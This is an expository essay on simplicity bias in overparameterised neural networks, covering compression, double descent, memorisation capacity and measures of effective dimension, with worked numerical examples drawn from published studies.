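# Simplicity bias in overparameterised neural networks, and whether deep learning compresses data into a causal model of its source

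## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to settle on simpler functions among those that fit its data about equally well. It attracts most attention in deep neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind today's language and image models, because these networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have far more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training examples exactly. An overparameterised network could fit those examples in countless ways, some little better than a lookup table, so the examples alone cannot explain why training so often produces a function that also works on new ones.

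Some researchers have built a larger claim on this observation. In their view deep learning is a form of data compression, the best compression of data is a model of whatever produced the data, and such a model will contain concepts that people already use. The claim breaks into four premises:

1. Among the many solutions that fit the data, training an overparameterised network finds a simple one.
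2. A simple solution that fits is a compressed description of the data.
3. The shortest description of the data models the process that caused it.
4. The latent variables of that model (the unobserved quantities it uses to account for the data) are ones that people would recognise.

These premises need different kinds of evidence. Experiments on network designs and training methods can show whether training finds simple functions. Those experiments alone can't settle whether short descriptions correspond to causes, because that depends on the world and on which data someone collected.

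### Parameters, loss and error

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four components. The architecture is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is an input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The data are $n$ pairs of inputs and correct outputs, sampled from a distribution that nobody knows in full. The task supplies a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, a score of how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule then changes the parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

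$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. This method is called gradient descent. Its common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

Suppose a network is given clips of a ball bouncing on the spot and has to predict the next frame. Its training error is the share of pixels it gets wrong on the clips used in training, and its test error is the share it gets wrong on clips held back from training. A network generalises when its test error is low, and it interpolates when its training error is zero. Loss can fall while error stays the same. For example, a network that gives a pixel's correct colour a probability of 0.6 makes no error on that pixel, but its loss can still fall as the probability rises towards 1.

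Classical learning theory offers a guarantee that links the two errors. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went over it in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. Low training error ensures low test error if the examples outnumber the model's degrees of freedom and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The proof works by counting functions. If a network can compute at most $|\mathcal{F}|$ different functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of them satisfies

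$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The count is finite because computers store parameters with finite precision, a point Sutskever also made. With $p$ parameters of 16 bits each, it is at most $2^{16p}$. If the network has as many parameters as training examples, the square root is at least 2.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. Real networks still do well in this range, and Simon and colleagues note that they generalise better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain. Counting everything a network could compute is evidently too crude, so researchers have turned to the functions that training reaches.

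### One video, three descriptions

The ball also shows what "compressed" means. Suppose a clip of the ball lasts ten seconds at 30 frames a second, and each frame has 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white. Storing it pixel by pixel takes 3 million bits.

Most pixels do not change from one frame to the next, so a more compact method stores the first frame and then lists the changes. If 30 pixels change each time and each needs a 14-bit address, the clip shrinks to about 136,000 bits. This second description uses a statistical regularity between frames and contains nothing about balls.

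A third description is a small simulator. It needs the ball's starting height and velocity, its radius and horizontal position, the strength of gravity, and the fraction of its speed the ball keeps after each bounce. These six numbers take 192 bits at 32 bits each, and the program that moves and draws the ball takes perhaps a few thousand more.

The simulator resembles the generating process, which is the mechanism in the world that produced the data. In this example, that mechanism consists of a ball, a floor, gravity and a camera. Velocity is a latent variable because it helps produce the frames but no pixel records it. The simulator can also serve as a causal model, which predicts what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. If someone halves the gravity term, the simulator draws the video that weaker gravity would have produced. The list of changed pixels can't predict this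 because it has no gravity term to change.

The limit of this shrinking has a name. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $U$ is a fixed computer that runs the program $p$. Switching to another programming language changes the value by at most a constant. Lecture slides from Tsinghua University set this measure beside Claude Shannon's information theory and note an advantage, that one need not know the exact distribution the data came from, and a drawback, that nobody can compute it in general. Any program that prints the video gives an upper limit on its complexity. No general method can certify that a still shorter program does not exist.

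In practice researchers work with description length, which adds the bits for the model to the bits for whatever the model fails to predict. The second part can be much larger than the first. Suppose camera noise flips one pixel in a hundred at random. Recording the flips takes about 0.08 bits per pixel, or some 242,000 bits for the clip, and no model of the ball can reduce that. Nearly all of the shortest description would then be a record of noise. A rough model of the motion, wrong by a few pixels at the ball's edge, might lengthen the total by only a few per cent. So getting the physics exactly right may improve even a very good compressor's results only slightly.

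### Accepting compression without causes

Someone can accept that training finds simple functions, and that simple functions compress the data, without accepting that the network has learned a causal model of the data's source. Suppose a lamp in the scene makes the ball cast a shadow on the wall, and the two move together in every frame. One program could compute the ball's height and derive the shadow's from it, while another computes the shadow's height and derives the ball's. The programs are about the same length and predict these clips equally well, so length gives no reason to prefer either. They differ in what they predict under an intervention. If the lamp is covered, the shadow vanishes while the ball keeps bouncing, and only the program that starts from the ball gets this right.

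A defender of the causal premise could fairly reply that more varied data would solve the problem. Once some clips show the lamp switching off, the shadow-first program needs extra code for a ball that moves without a shadow, and the ball-first program becomes the shorter one. The premise then holds for this scene, but it depends on whether the data contain the right variation, which is a property of the data set and not of how well the network compresses it.

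The premise about human concepts can fail even where the causal one holds. Between bounces, the ball's height $y$ at successive frames obeys

$$y_{t+1} = 2y_t - y_{t-1} - g\,\Delta t^2$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ the time between frames. A network could therefore carry the last two heights forward and never form a separate quantity for velocity. It could equally track the ball's energy and how far it has got through its current bounce. Each pair of variables holds the same information as position and velocity, and each supports the same predictions. With the two heights, a person recovers velocity by one subtraction and a division. In a network with thousands of internal quantities, mixed together in some arbitrary way, the translation might be hopeless to find, and the network would predict just as well.

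### Who holds which premises

Sutskever asserted the first two claims in his talk. He described SGD as a search over programs, carried out over a network's parameters, and argued that larger networks come closer to the ideal Kolmogorov compressor. He went further on causes in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. There he disputed the view that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) can never take a system beyond human performance, arguing that good enough prediction requires understanding the reality behind the text. He did not extend the argument to human concepts. In the talk, he conceded that the theory does not explain why networks' representations (the patterns of internal activity that encode inputs) are so often linearly separable, meaning that a very simple classifier can use them to tell categories apart.

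A related hypothesis among researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks is that deep learning is program synthesis, meaning a search for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that capture structure in the process behind the data. This hypothesis includes the first three premises, at least as a conjecture. It does not require the fourth, and its defenders accept that a network's program may use something like an instruction set that people cannot yet read.

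Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, start from the similarity between different networks. They assert the simplicity premise outright and add that the bias strengthens as models grow. They expect networks to converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", which is less than a causal model. Their formal argument concerns how often two observations occur close together in time. That measure is symmetric, so it could not be used to distinguish the ball from its shadow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly distinguishes models that come to share statistical structure from models that recover the structure of reality, and finds that the hypothesis has not yet met the conditions for the stronger reading. Huh and colleagues have some evidence on human concepts from colour, where patterns of co-occurrence in text and in images both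 yield a layout close to human perception. They also warn that developers often set out to build human-like systems, which could produce part of the resemblance.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he labels speculative, in effect denies the simplicity premise for present-day networks. He thinks they learn only an efficient mixture of memorised data and statistical shortcuts (features that predict the answer in training and fail when conditions change), and so miss "the true underlying algorithm or latent manifold". The manifold here is the smaller set of underlying variables along which the data really vary. He thinks far larger networks, trained differently, would find it and generalise much as people do. He therefore predicts that the chain will hold under conditions nobody has yet tried at scale.

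### Two ways of training past the fit

Training "past the limit of the training loss" can mean either of two experiments. In one, a researcher trains a series of increasingly large networks. Beyond the size at which a network first interpolates, extra parameters cannot reduce the training error, so any further change in test error must come from which interpolating solution training finds. In the other, the researcher keeps training a single network after it gets every training example right. Its parameters can still change because the loss may still fall slightly, or because of regularisation, an added pressure towards simpler solutions such as a penalty on large parameters.

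Results about network size do not carry over to training time, or vice versa. Huh and colleagues' statement that bigger models have a stronger simplicity bias is about size, whereas grokking is a change over training time, in which accuracy on unseen data rises suddenly long after the network has fitted its training data. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tracked a compression-based measure of network complexity through such runs. Complexity rose while the networks memorised their examples, then fell in the regularised network as it began to generalise. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the network never generalised, so extra training time alone was not enough. Branwen proposes both a vastly larger network and a long training run with strong regularisation, so a success would not by itself show which of the two was responsible.

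## What happens when a model has more parameters than it needs

A large network might do well on new examples because it is less flexible than its parameter count suggests. If training could reach only fairly regular functions, a network that fitted 50,000 labelled photographs would have had to find some real pattern in them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by removing the pattern. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a class drawn at random. Then they trained the same networks with the same settings. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. These are the accuracies without explicit regularisation:

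| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
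| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The three CIFAR-10 networks have between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, at least 24 for every training image. Training them on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. They could also fit images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, training error still reached zero, while test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, towards the 90% expected from random guessing. So a network can learn the pattern that remains in the labels while also memorising the wrong ones.

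*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the networks had been effectively simple, they would have had high training error on the random labels. Capacity therefore can't explain the difference within each pair of rows. Both runs in a pair use the same network, size and optimiser, so any measure computed from those alone is the same for both. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, is close to its maximum of 1 here, so the guarantee based on it is as uninformative as the one from counting functions.

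Explicit regularisation explains only part of the difference. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

### One data point and two weights

Something must select among the many functions that fit. The smallest case is a linear model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has a single training example, $x = (1, 1)$ with $y = 2$. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits it exactly, including $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(100, -98)$. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, its gradient is

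$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)\,(1, 1)$$

The two components of the gradient are equal, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weights move from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $(0.75, 0.75)$, then $(0.875, 0.875)$, and converge on $(1, 1)$. They can never reach $(100, -98)$, where the weights differ by 198, because they start equal and every step keeps them equal.

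The pair $(1, 1)$ has the smallest norm, or length, $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, of all the exact fits. Its norm is about 1.4, while that of $(100, -98)$ is about 140. Smaller weights make predictions less sensitive to the input. If the input changes slightly to $(1.1, 1)$, the first pair predicts 2.1 and the second predicts 12. Both pairs have the same loss, so the preference for the less sensitive function is an implicit bias, which comes from the update rule and the starting point. The same procedure would end at $(100, -98)$ if it started from $(99, -99)$.

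The argument extends to any number of examples. Put $n$ inputs with $d > n$ features into the rows of a matrix $X$, and suppose no input is a combination of the others. Each step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so a run that starts from zero ends at $w = X^\top\alpha$ for some vector $\alpha$. Since the fit is exact, $XX^\top\alpha = y$, which gives

$$w = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$$

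This is the exact fit with the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues, who give this derivation, warn against reading too much into it. When they tested such a model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved. Researchers can use the norm to separate good fits from bad ones that use the same features, but not to determine which features suit the problem.

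### Why test error peaks and then falls

Textbooks draw test error as a U-shaped curve. Error falls as a growing model captures more of the pattern, then rises as it begins to fit the noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and found that error falls again, a shape they named double descent. In one experiment, they described 10,000 MNIST digits by a growing number of random features, which are fixed random functions of the pixels, and fitted only the weights on those features. When several sets of weights fit the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could first fit every example, and the model was useless as a classifier at that size. With more features, the error fell below the lowest error of any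 smaller model.

Adding one example to the two-weight model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the new example is $x = (1, 1.01)$ with a slightly wrong label, 2.1 instead of 2.01. The two weights must now satisfy two equations, and the only solution is $(-8, 10)$. The two inputs are almost identical, so the model needs a large weight to turn the small difference between them into a difference of 0.1 in the output. For a new input $(1, 2)$, the model predicts 12, but the right answer is 3.

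Adding a third feature, equal to 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, makes many exact fits possible again. The one with the smallest norm is approximately $(1, 1, 0.09)$, where the third weight fits the labelling mistake. For a new input $(1, 2, 0)$ the model predicts 3.0, and even if the third feature were 1 the prediction would be off by only 0.09. With a correct label, two weights would have recovered $(1, 1)$ exactly, which is why noisy labels make the peak higher.

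Belkin and colleagues saw the norm shrink in the same way. When they fitted a curve through ten points, the norm of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks, which learn their features as well as the weights on them. With 4,000 training digits and ten outputs, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. They conjectured that these networks also favour small norms, and the error curve is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

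Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in modern deep networks, over training time as well as size. Parameter counts can't locate a peak over training time, because the same network can fit more examples if it trains for longer. They therefore defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure gets close to zero training error. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out their conjecture that anything that raises this number will lower test error if the number is well below or well above the size of the data set, but may lower or raise test error if the two are about equal.

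The conjecture accounts for the finding that more data can make a network worse. A network that easily fits one data set may only just fit a larger one, so the added examples can push it onto the peak in test error. But the conjecture is imprecise, since it puts no figure on "well below" or "well above". OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, adds that the effect shows up when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation, so a well-tuned network may never show it.

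Newer evidence suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fit instead of averaging over many. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. With such labels, the best possible prediction gives each class a one-in-ten chance, for a test loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Near the peak, single networks trained by SGD had an average test loss of 8.66, so their predictions were confidently wrong. Cheng and Spiegel then averaged the predictions of eight noisy training runs to approximate averaging over every plausible setting of the parameters. The averaged predictions had a test loss of 2.30, with no peak.

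Those noisy runs also included an explicit preference for small weights, so the comparison changes more than one thing. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary SGD networks, the results were weaker. With a fifth of the labels randomised, they had to average 32 networks to remove the rise in error they were tracking. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks still left a rise in the loss.

### Whether any of this is special to neural networks

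Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it is not. His main example is a polynomial with many terms, $f(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j$, and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x, w)) + \sum_{j}\gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The first part measures how badly the polynomial fits. The second penalises weights on high powers more than weights on low ones. If the data lie on a straight line, many 15th-order polynomials fit them, but the line has the smallest penalty. If the data curve, the polynomial uses higher powers as far as necessary to fit them. Wilson compared this polynomial with an unpenalised 15th-order one and a 2nd-order one, on three problems of different complexity and with varying amounts of data. The penalised version did as well as the others or better throughout. A 150th-order version fits pure noise perfectly and still fits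 a sensible curve to structured data, the same pattern Zhang and colleagues found in networks.

He calls this a soft inductive bias. The model rules nothing out but prefers some solutions to others that fit equally well. Learning theory has long had a guarantee for such models. If we give every function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1, the bound from counting functions still holds with $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ under the square root.

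The bound remains uninformative if all the weights are equal, but unequal weights give a useful guarantee for a function that started with a high weight, however many others the network could have computed. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple. Wilson replies that one exists if $P(h)$ is larger for functions with a smaller compressed size. He cites a bound of this type that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

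The polynomial shows that flexibility does no harm when the model also has a suitable preference. But Wilson wrote that preference into the loss, so the example can't show that a network trained without regularisation has one. A blog post about Nakkiran and colleagues' work, also titled *Deep Double Descent* (2019), gives a closer parallel. In it, a polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

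In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments on methods other than neural networks and found that each double descent plot joined two different ways of adding parameters. For decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first grew one tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Test error follows the ordinary U or L shape as the single tree grows, and falls steadily as more trees are averaged. The peak sits wherever the experimenter switches from one to the other, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

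The switch is harder to see in linear regression. With more than $n$ features, the smallest-norm fit is equivalent to an ordinary regression on $n$ combinations of the features. Adding more features improves those combinations but doesn't increase their number.

To replace the raw count, Curth and colleagues write each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$, and define the effective number of parameters over a set of $m$ inputs as

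$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert s(x_j)\rVert^2$$

In the small example, the model with two weights computes its prediction at the input $(1, 2)$ as $-99$ times the first label plus 100 times the second, so it magnifies an error in either label about a hundredfold. Its effective number of parameters there is about 39,600. Adding a third feature, set to 0 at that input, changes the multipliers to about 1.5 and 0.005 and lowers the effective number to about 4.5, even though the model now has three weights. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, the second descent folded back into a U-shaped curve.

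That removes the conflict with classical statistics, but error still peaks and then falls as the model grows, and the new measure can be computed only after the model has been specified and fitted. Curth and colleagues also limit their claim to methods other than deep networks. They agree with Wilson that raw parameter counts are a poor guide to complexity, but disagree about linear regression. Wilson holds that an effective dimension based on the curvature of the loss falls beyond the threshold, while Curth and colleagues hold that it does not.

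### Whether language models are overparameterised

All of this concerns networks that can fit their training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues doubted that all image networks could. They estimated that a network needs one parameter per example per class, which is about a billion for ImageNet. That estimate is too high, because Inception V3 memorised 95% of the random ImageNet labels with roughly 24 million parameters. Bits are the better unit for comparing a model with its data. A random label out of 1,000 carries just under 10 bits, so the full set of labels carries about 12.8 million bits, or around half a bit per parameter.

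Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity in bits. They trained small language models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, and the sequences contain no pattern to learn, so if a trained model allows them to be encoded in fewer bits, it must have memorised some of the data. As the data grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off, on average at 3.5 bits per parameter in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.8 in 32-bit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for small models trained on random labels. Capacity is therefore not a constant of the architecture, and seems to depend on the data and the training.

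The disagreement hardly matters for large language models. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. It could store one bit for every 520 tokens at 3.6 bits per parameter, their headline estimate, or one for every 2,400 at 0.78 bits. Nobody measured either figure on a model that large, but a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits, which would still allow only one bit for every 117 tokens. Ordinary text carries far more information than that, so the model can't memorise all of its training data. Wilson also says that language models are often not overparameterised.

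Language models also typically train on most of their data only about once. The loss on each new batch is in effect a test loss, and the model doesn't get the repeated exposure that lets an image network drive its training loss to zero.

Morris and colleagues found double descent in language models too, by varying the amount of data. On web text with duplicates removed, test loss was highest when the amount of data roughly matched the model's capacity, and fell as the data grew further. They suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which produces generalisation.

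If they are right, large language models generalise partly because they have too few parameters to memorise their training data, whereas the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had enough and generalised anyway. Double descent in image networks would then be weak evidence about language models. But limited capacity doesn't fully determine which function a language model learns. A model with billions of parameters could presumably reach nearly the same loss in many ways, for example by storing more facts and fewer rules, so it too may need a preference for simple functions.

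Repeating the data could move a language model into the overparameterised range, because a second copy of a text adds no information. If each token carried three bits that the model could not predict from general patterns, the 8-billion-parameter model would have room for about 10 billion distinct tokens, however many times it was trained on them. Storing that much might take many passes over the data. In Morris and colleagues' runs on random tokens, the largest data set had 8 million sequences. After a million training steps, or about 256 passes over that set, the model had stored little more than half of what it stored from smaller sets.

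Real web text also repeats some passages far more than others. Morris and colleagues found that, with enough data, their models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones. But they had removed duplicates from the data first, so the result does not cover passages that appear on thousands of pages, such as a licence or a prayer.

A language model can, however, be heavily overparameterised during fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small specialised data set. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each make 5 million tokens. If fine-tuning adjusts all 8 billion parameters, there are 1,600 parameters for every token.

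## Measuring how many dimensions a trained network uses

Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 5 million tokens leaves most of its degrees of freedom unconstrained by the data. The model's behaviour may still depend on only a few combinations of parameters. The number of these combinations would then describe its complexity better than the number of parameters. Huh, Cheung and colleagues claim that larger models have a stronger simplicity bias, which suggests that the number of combinations should fall as models grow, and one could test this.

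Researchers count dimensions in at least four ways:

| Measure | What it counts or measures |
|---|---|
| Effective dimension | directions in parameter space along which the loss curves sharply |
| Intrinsic dimension | adjustable numbers that training needs in order to succeed |
| Effective rank | directions over which a network's activations spread |
| Learning coefficient | how fast the set of good parameter settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss |

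These can move in different directions as a network grows, so a claim about "lower-dimensional solutions" means little until someone names the measure.

### Directions in which the loss curves

Near a minimum of the loss, some changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply and others hardly affect it. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, captures this. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a measure from the early 1990s that turns these curvatures into a count:

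$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant that sets what counts as sharp. Suppose a network has four parameters, the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.001, and $\alpha = 1$. The four terms are 0.990, 0.909, 0.010 and 0.001, so the effective dimension is about 1.91. This is close to two because the data fix two directions and barely constrain the others. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the effective dimension of the same network would be 3.41, so the measure can only be interpreted alongside the chosen $\alpha$.

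Maddox and colleagues checked that moving a network's parameters along the flat directions leaves its predictions unchanged. They trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points on a two-dimensional spiral, then moved its parameters within the 500 flattest directions. The network still labelled every point as before, even though the move had a length of about 10, half that of the parameter vector. A move of length 0.1 within the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

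Maddox and colleagues then trained ResNet18s, standard image networks with 18 layers, at many widths on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Among the networks whose training loss was close to zero, the wider ones had a lower effective dimension and a lower test loss. Effective dimension therefore followed the second descent of the test loss, although they computed it from training data alone. Parameter count did not explain the improvement, however. When they varied the width and depth of a simpler convolutional network, the wide, shallow versions fitted the training data but had a high effective dimension and test loss, both of which were lower in deeper versions.

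The ResNet figures were calculated from only the 100 largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1 to the sum, so the estimate could never reach 100, and it leaves out any difference among the millions of smaller eigenvalues. Maddox and colleagues could compute every eigenvalue for small networks, and they found a similar trend with width.

A more basic problem is that curvature depends on how the parameters express a function. For example, a single unit that computes $a\max(0, bx)$ can be fitted to the example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ with the loss $\tfrac12(ab - 1)^2$. Every positive pair with $ab = 1$ gives the same function, but the Hessian there has eigenvalues $a^2 + b^2$ and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the effective dimension is 0.67 at $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and 0.99 at $(10, 0.1)$.

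Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this and say they compare only models with the same parameterisation, but networks of different widths don't strictly meet that condition. The typical size of a weight also usually changes with width, so part of the trend could reflect scale. Rescaling at an exact minimum can't change the number of zero eigenvalues, so counting those would be safer. But trained networks tend to have many tiny but nonzero eigenvalues, and someone must still decide which to ignore.

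A proof limits the number of directions in one idealised case, a network with a single hidden layer of unlimited width that noisy SGD trains until the distribution of its units stops changing. By then the units' input weights and biases line up along at most $2\mathcal{P} - 1$ directions, and the network computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces. Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two labelled groups. Ten points in a plane, no three in a line, allow 92 such labellings and hence up to 183 directions. The limit grows rapidly with the number of examples and input features. The proof therefore guarantees a finite effective width but not necessarily a small one, and it does not imply that a wider network uses fewer directions than a narrower one.

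### How many numbers training needs

Curvature describes the surroundings of one solution. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how much freedom training needs to find any solution at all. They froze a network's $D$ initial weights $\theta_0$, drew a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, froze that too, and trained only a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers:

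$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

They then raised $d$ until the network reached 90% of a baseline accuracy. That value of $d$ is its intrinsic dimension.

Their toy problem shows why a random subspace can work. It has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which the weights can move without affecting the loss. A random ten-dimensional slice through the weight space will almost certainly meet this flat, 990-dimensional set of solutions, just as a random line in three dimensions will almost certainly meet a given plane. Training in random subspaces did start to succeed when the subspace had $d = 10$ dimensions.

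A network with 199,210 weights that classified MNIST digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Storing it as 750 numbers and two random seeds takes 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793. Li and colleagues then measured 20 such networks, with one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 units. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24.1, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, much of which may be noise. They concluded that each additional weight adds a dimension to the set of solutions. By this measure, training a larger network from scratch allows more ways of expressing a solution but doesn't produce solutions of lower dimension. Architecture made more difference than size, since a convolutional network with 44,426 weights had an intrinsic dimension of only about 290.

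The threshold was low, because a network that misreads one digit in ten performs poorly. When Li and colleagues required performance indistinguishable from an ordinary network's, the measured dimension varied widely and was sometimes close to the total number of weights.

In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest $d$ for which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability 1. On a flat solution set, this equals the number of independent constraints. On other sets, it can fail to reflect freedom in the weights. If the good settings of two weights fill a disc, a random line may miss the disc, so the intrinsic dimension is 2, the same as if only one setting worked. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest allowing a small chance of failure or a small excess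 loss in practice, but the result then depends on the tolerance. Their definition also requires only that the plane contain a solution, whereas in an experiment gradient descent must find it. For deep networks with the common ReLU activation, they prove an upper bound but no lower one, because nobody has yet characterised the full set of solutions.

The evidence that larger models need fewer trainable values comes from fine-tuning. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the same method to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models from 2018 and 2019. The tasks included deciding whether two sentences paraphrase each other, with about 3,700 training examples, and whether two questions mean the same, with about 363,000. The table shows how many trainable values were needed to reach 90% of the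 performance of full fine-tuning. The "direct" method treats all weights alike, and the "layered" method also learns a scale for each layer.

| Model | Paraphrases, layered | Paraphrases, direct | Questions, layered | Questions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

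The larger model of each pair needed fewer values in every comparison except paraphrases with the direct method, where BERT-Large needed more than BERT-Base. Aghajanyan and colleagues then measured models from eight families and found a strong downward trend in the number of values needed as model size increased. The models also differed in their training. A controlled comparison would have required training RoBERTa from scratch at many sizes, which Aghajanyan and colleagues considered computationally infeasible.

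Training could account for part of the trend toward lower intrinsic dimension in larger models. When RoBERTa-Base was retrained and tested every 10,000 updates, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily, although the model's size never changed. A large model might therefore need less adjustment simply because it has learned more from its training text. Intrinsic dimension also measures only the adjustment to the pretrained model. The 207 values for RoBERTa-Large are added to about 355 million pretrained weights, so they show how close the pretrained model already is to solving the task, but put no limit on how complicated that model is.

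### How much of the parameter space a solution fills

The curvature measure fails at some minima. Consider two networks, each with a single weight $w$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1. One has the loss $w^2$, which is below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/2}$. The other has the loss $w^4$, which is below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/4}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, 1% of weights meet the first condition and 10% meet the second, and the ratio grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Yet the second derivative of $w^4$ is zero at its flatter minimum, so the effective dimension there is zero, as though the data did not constrain the weight at all.

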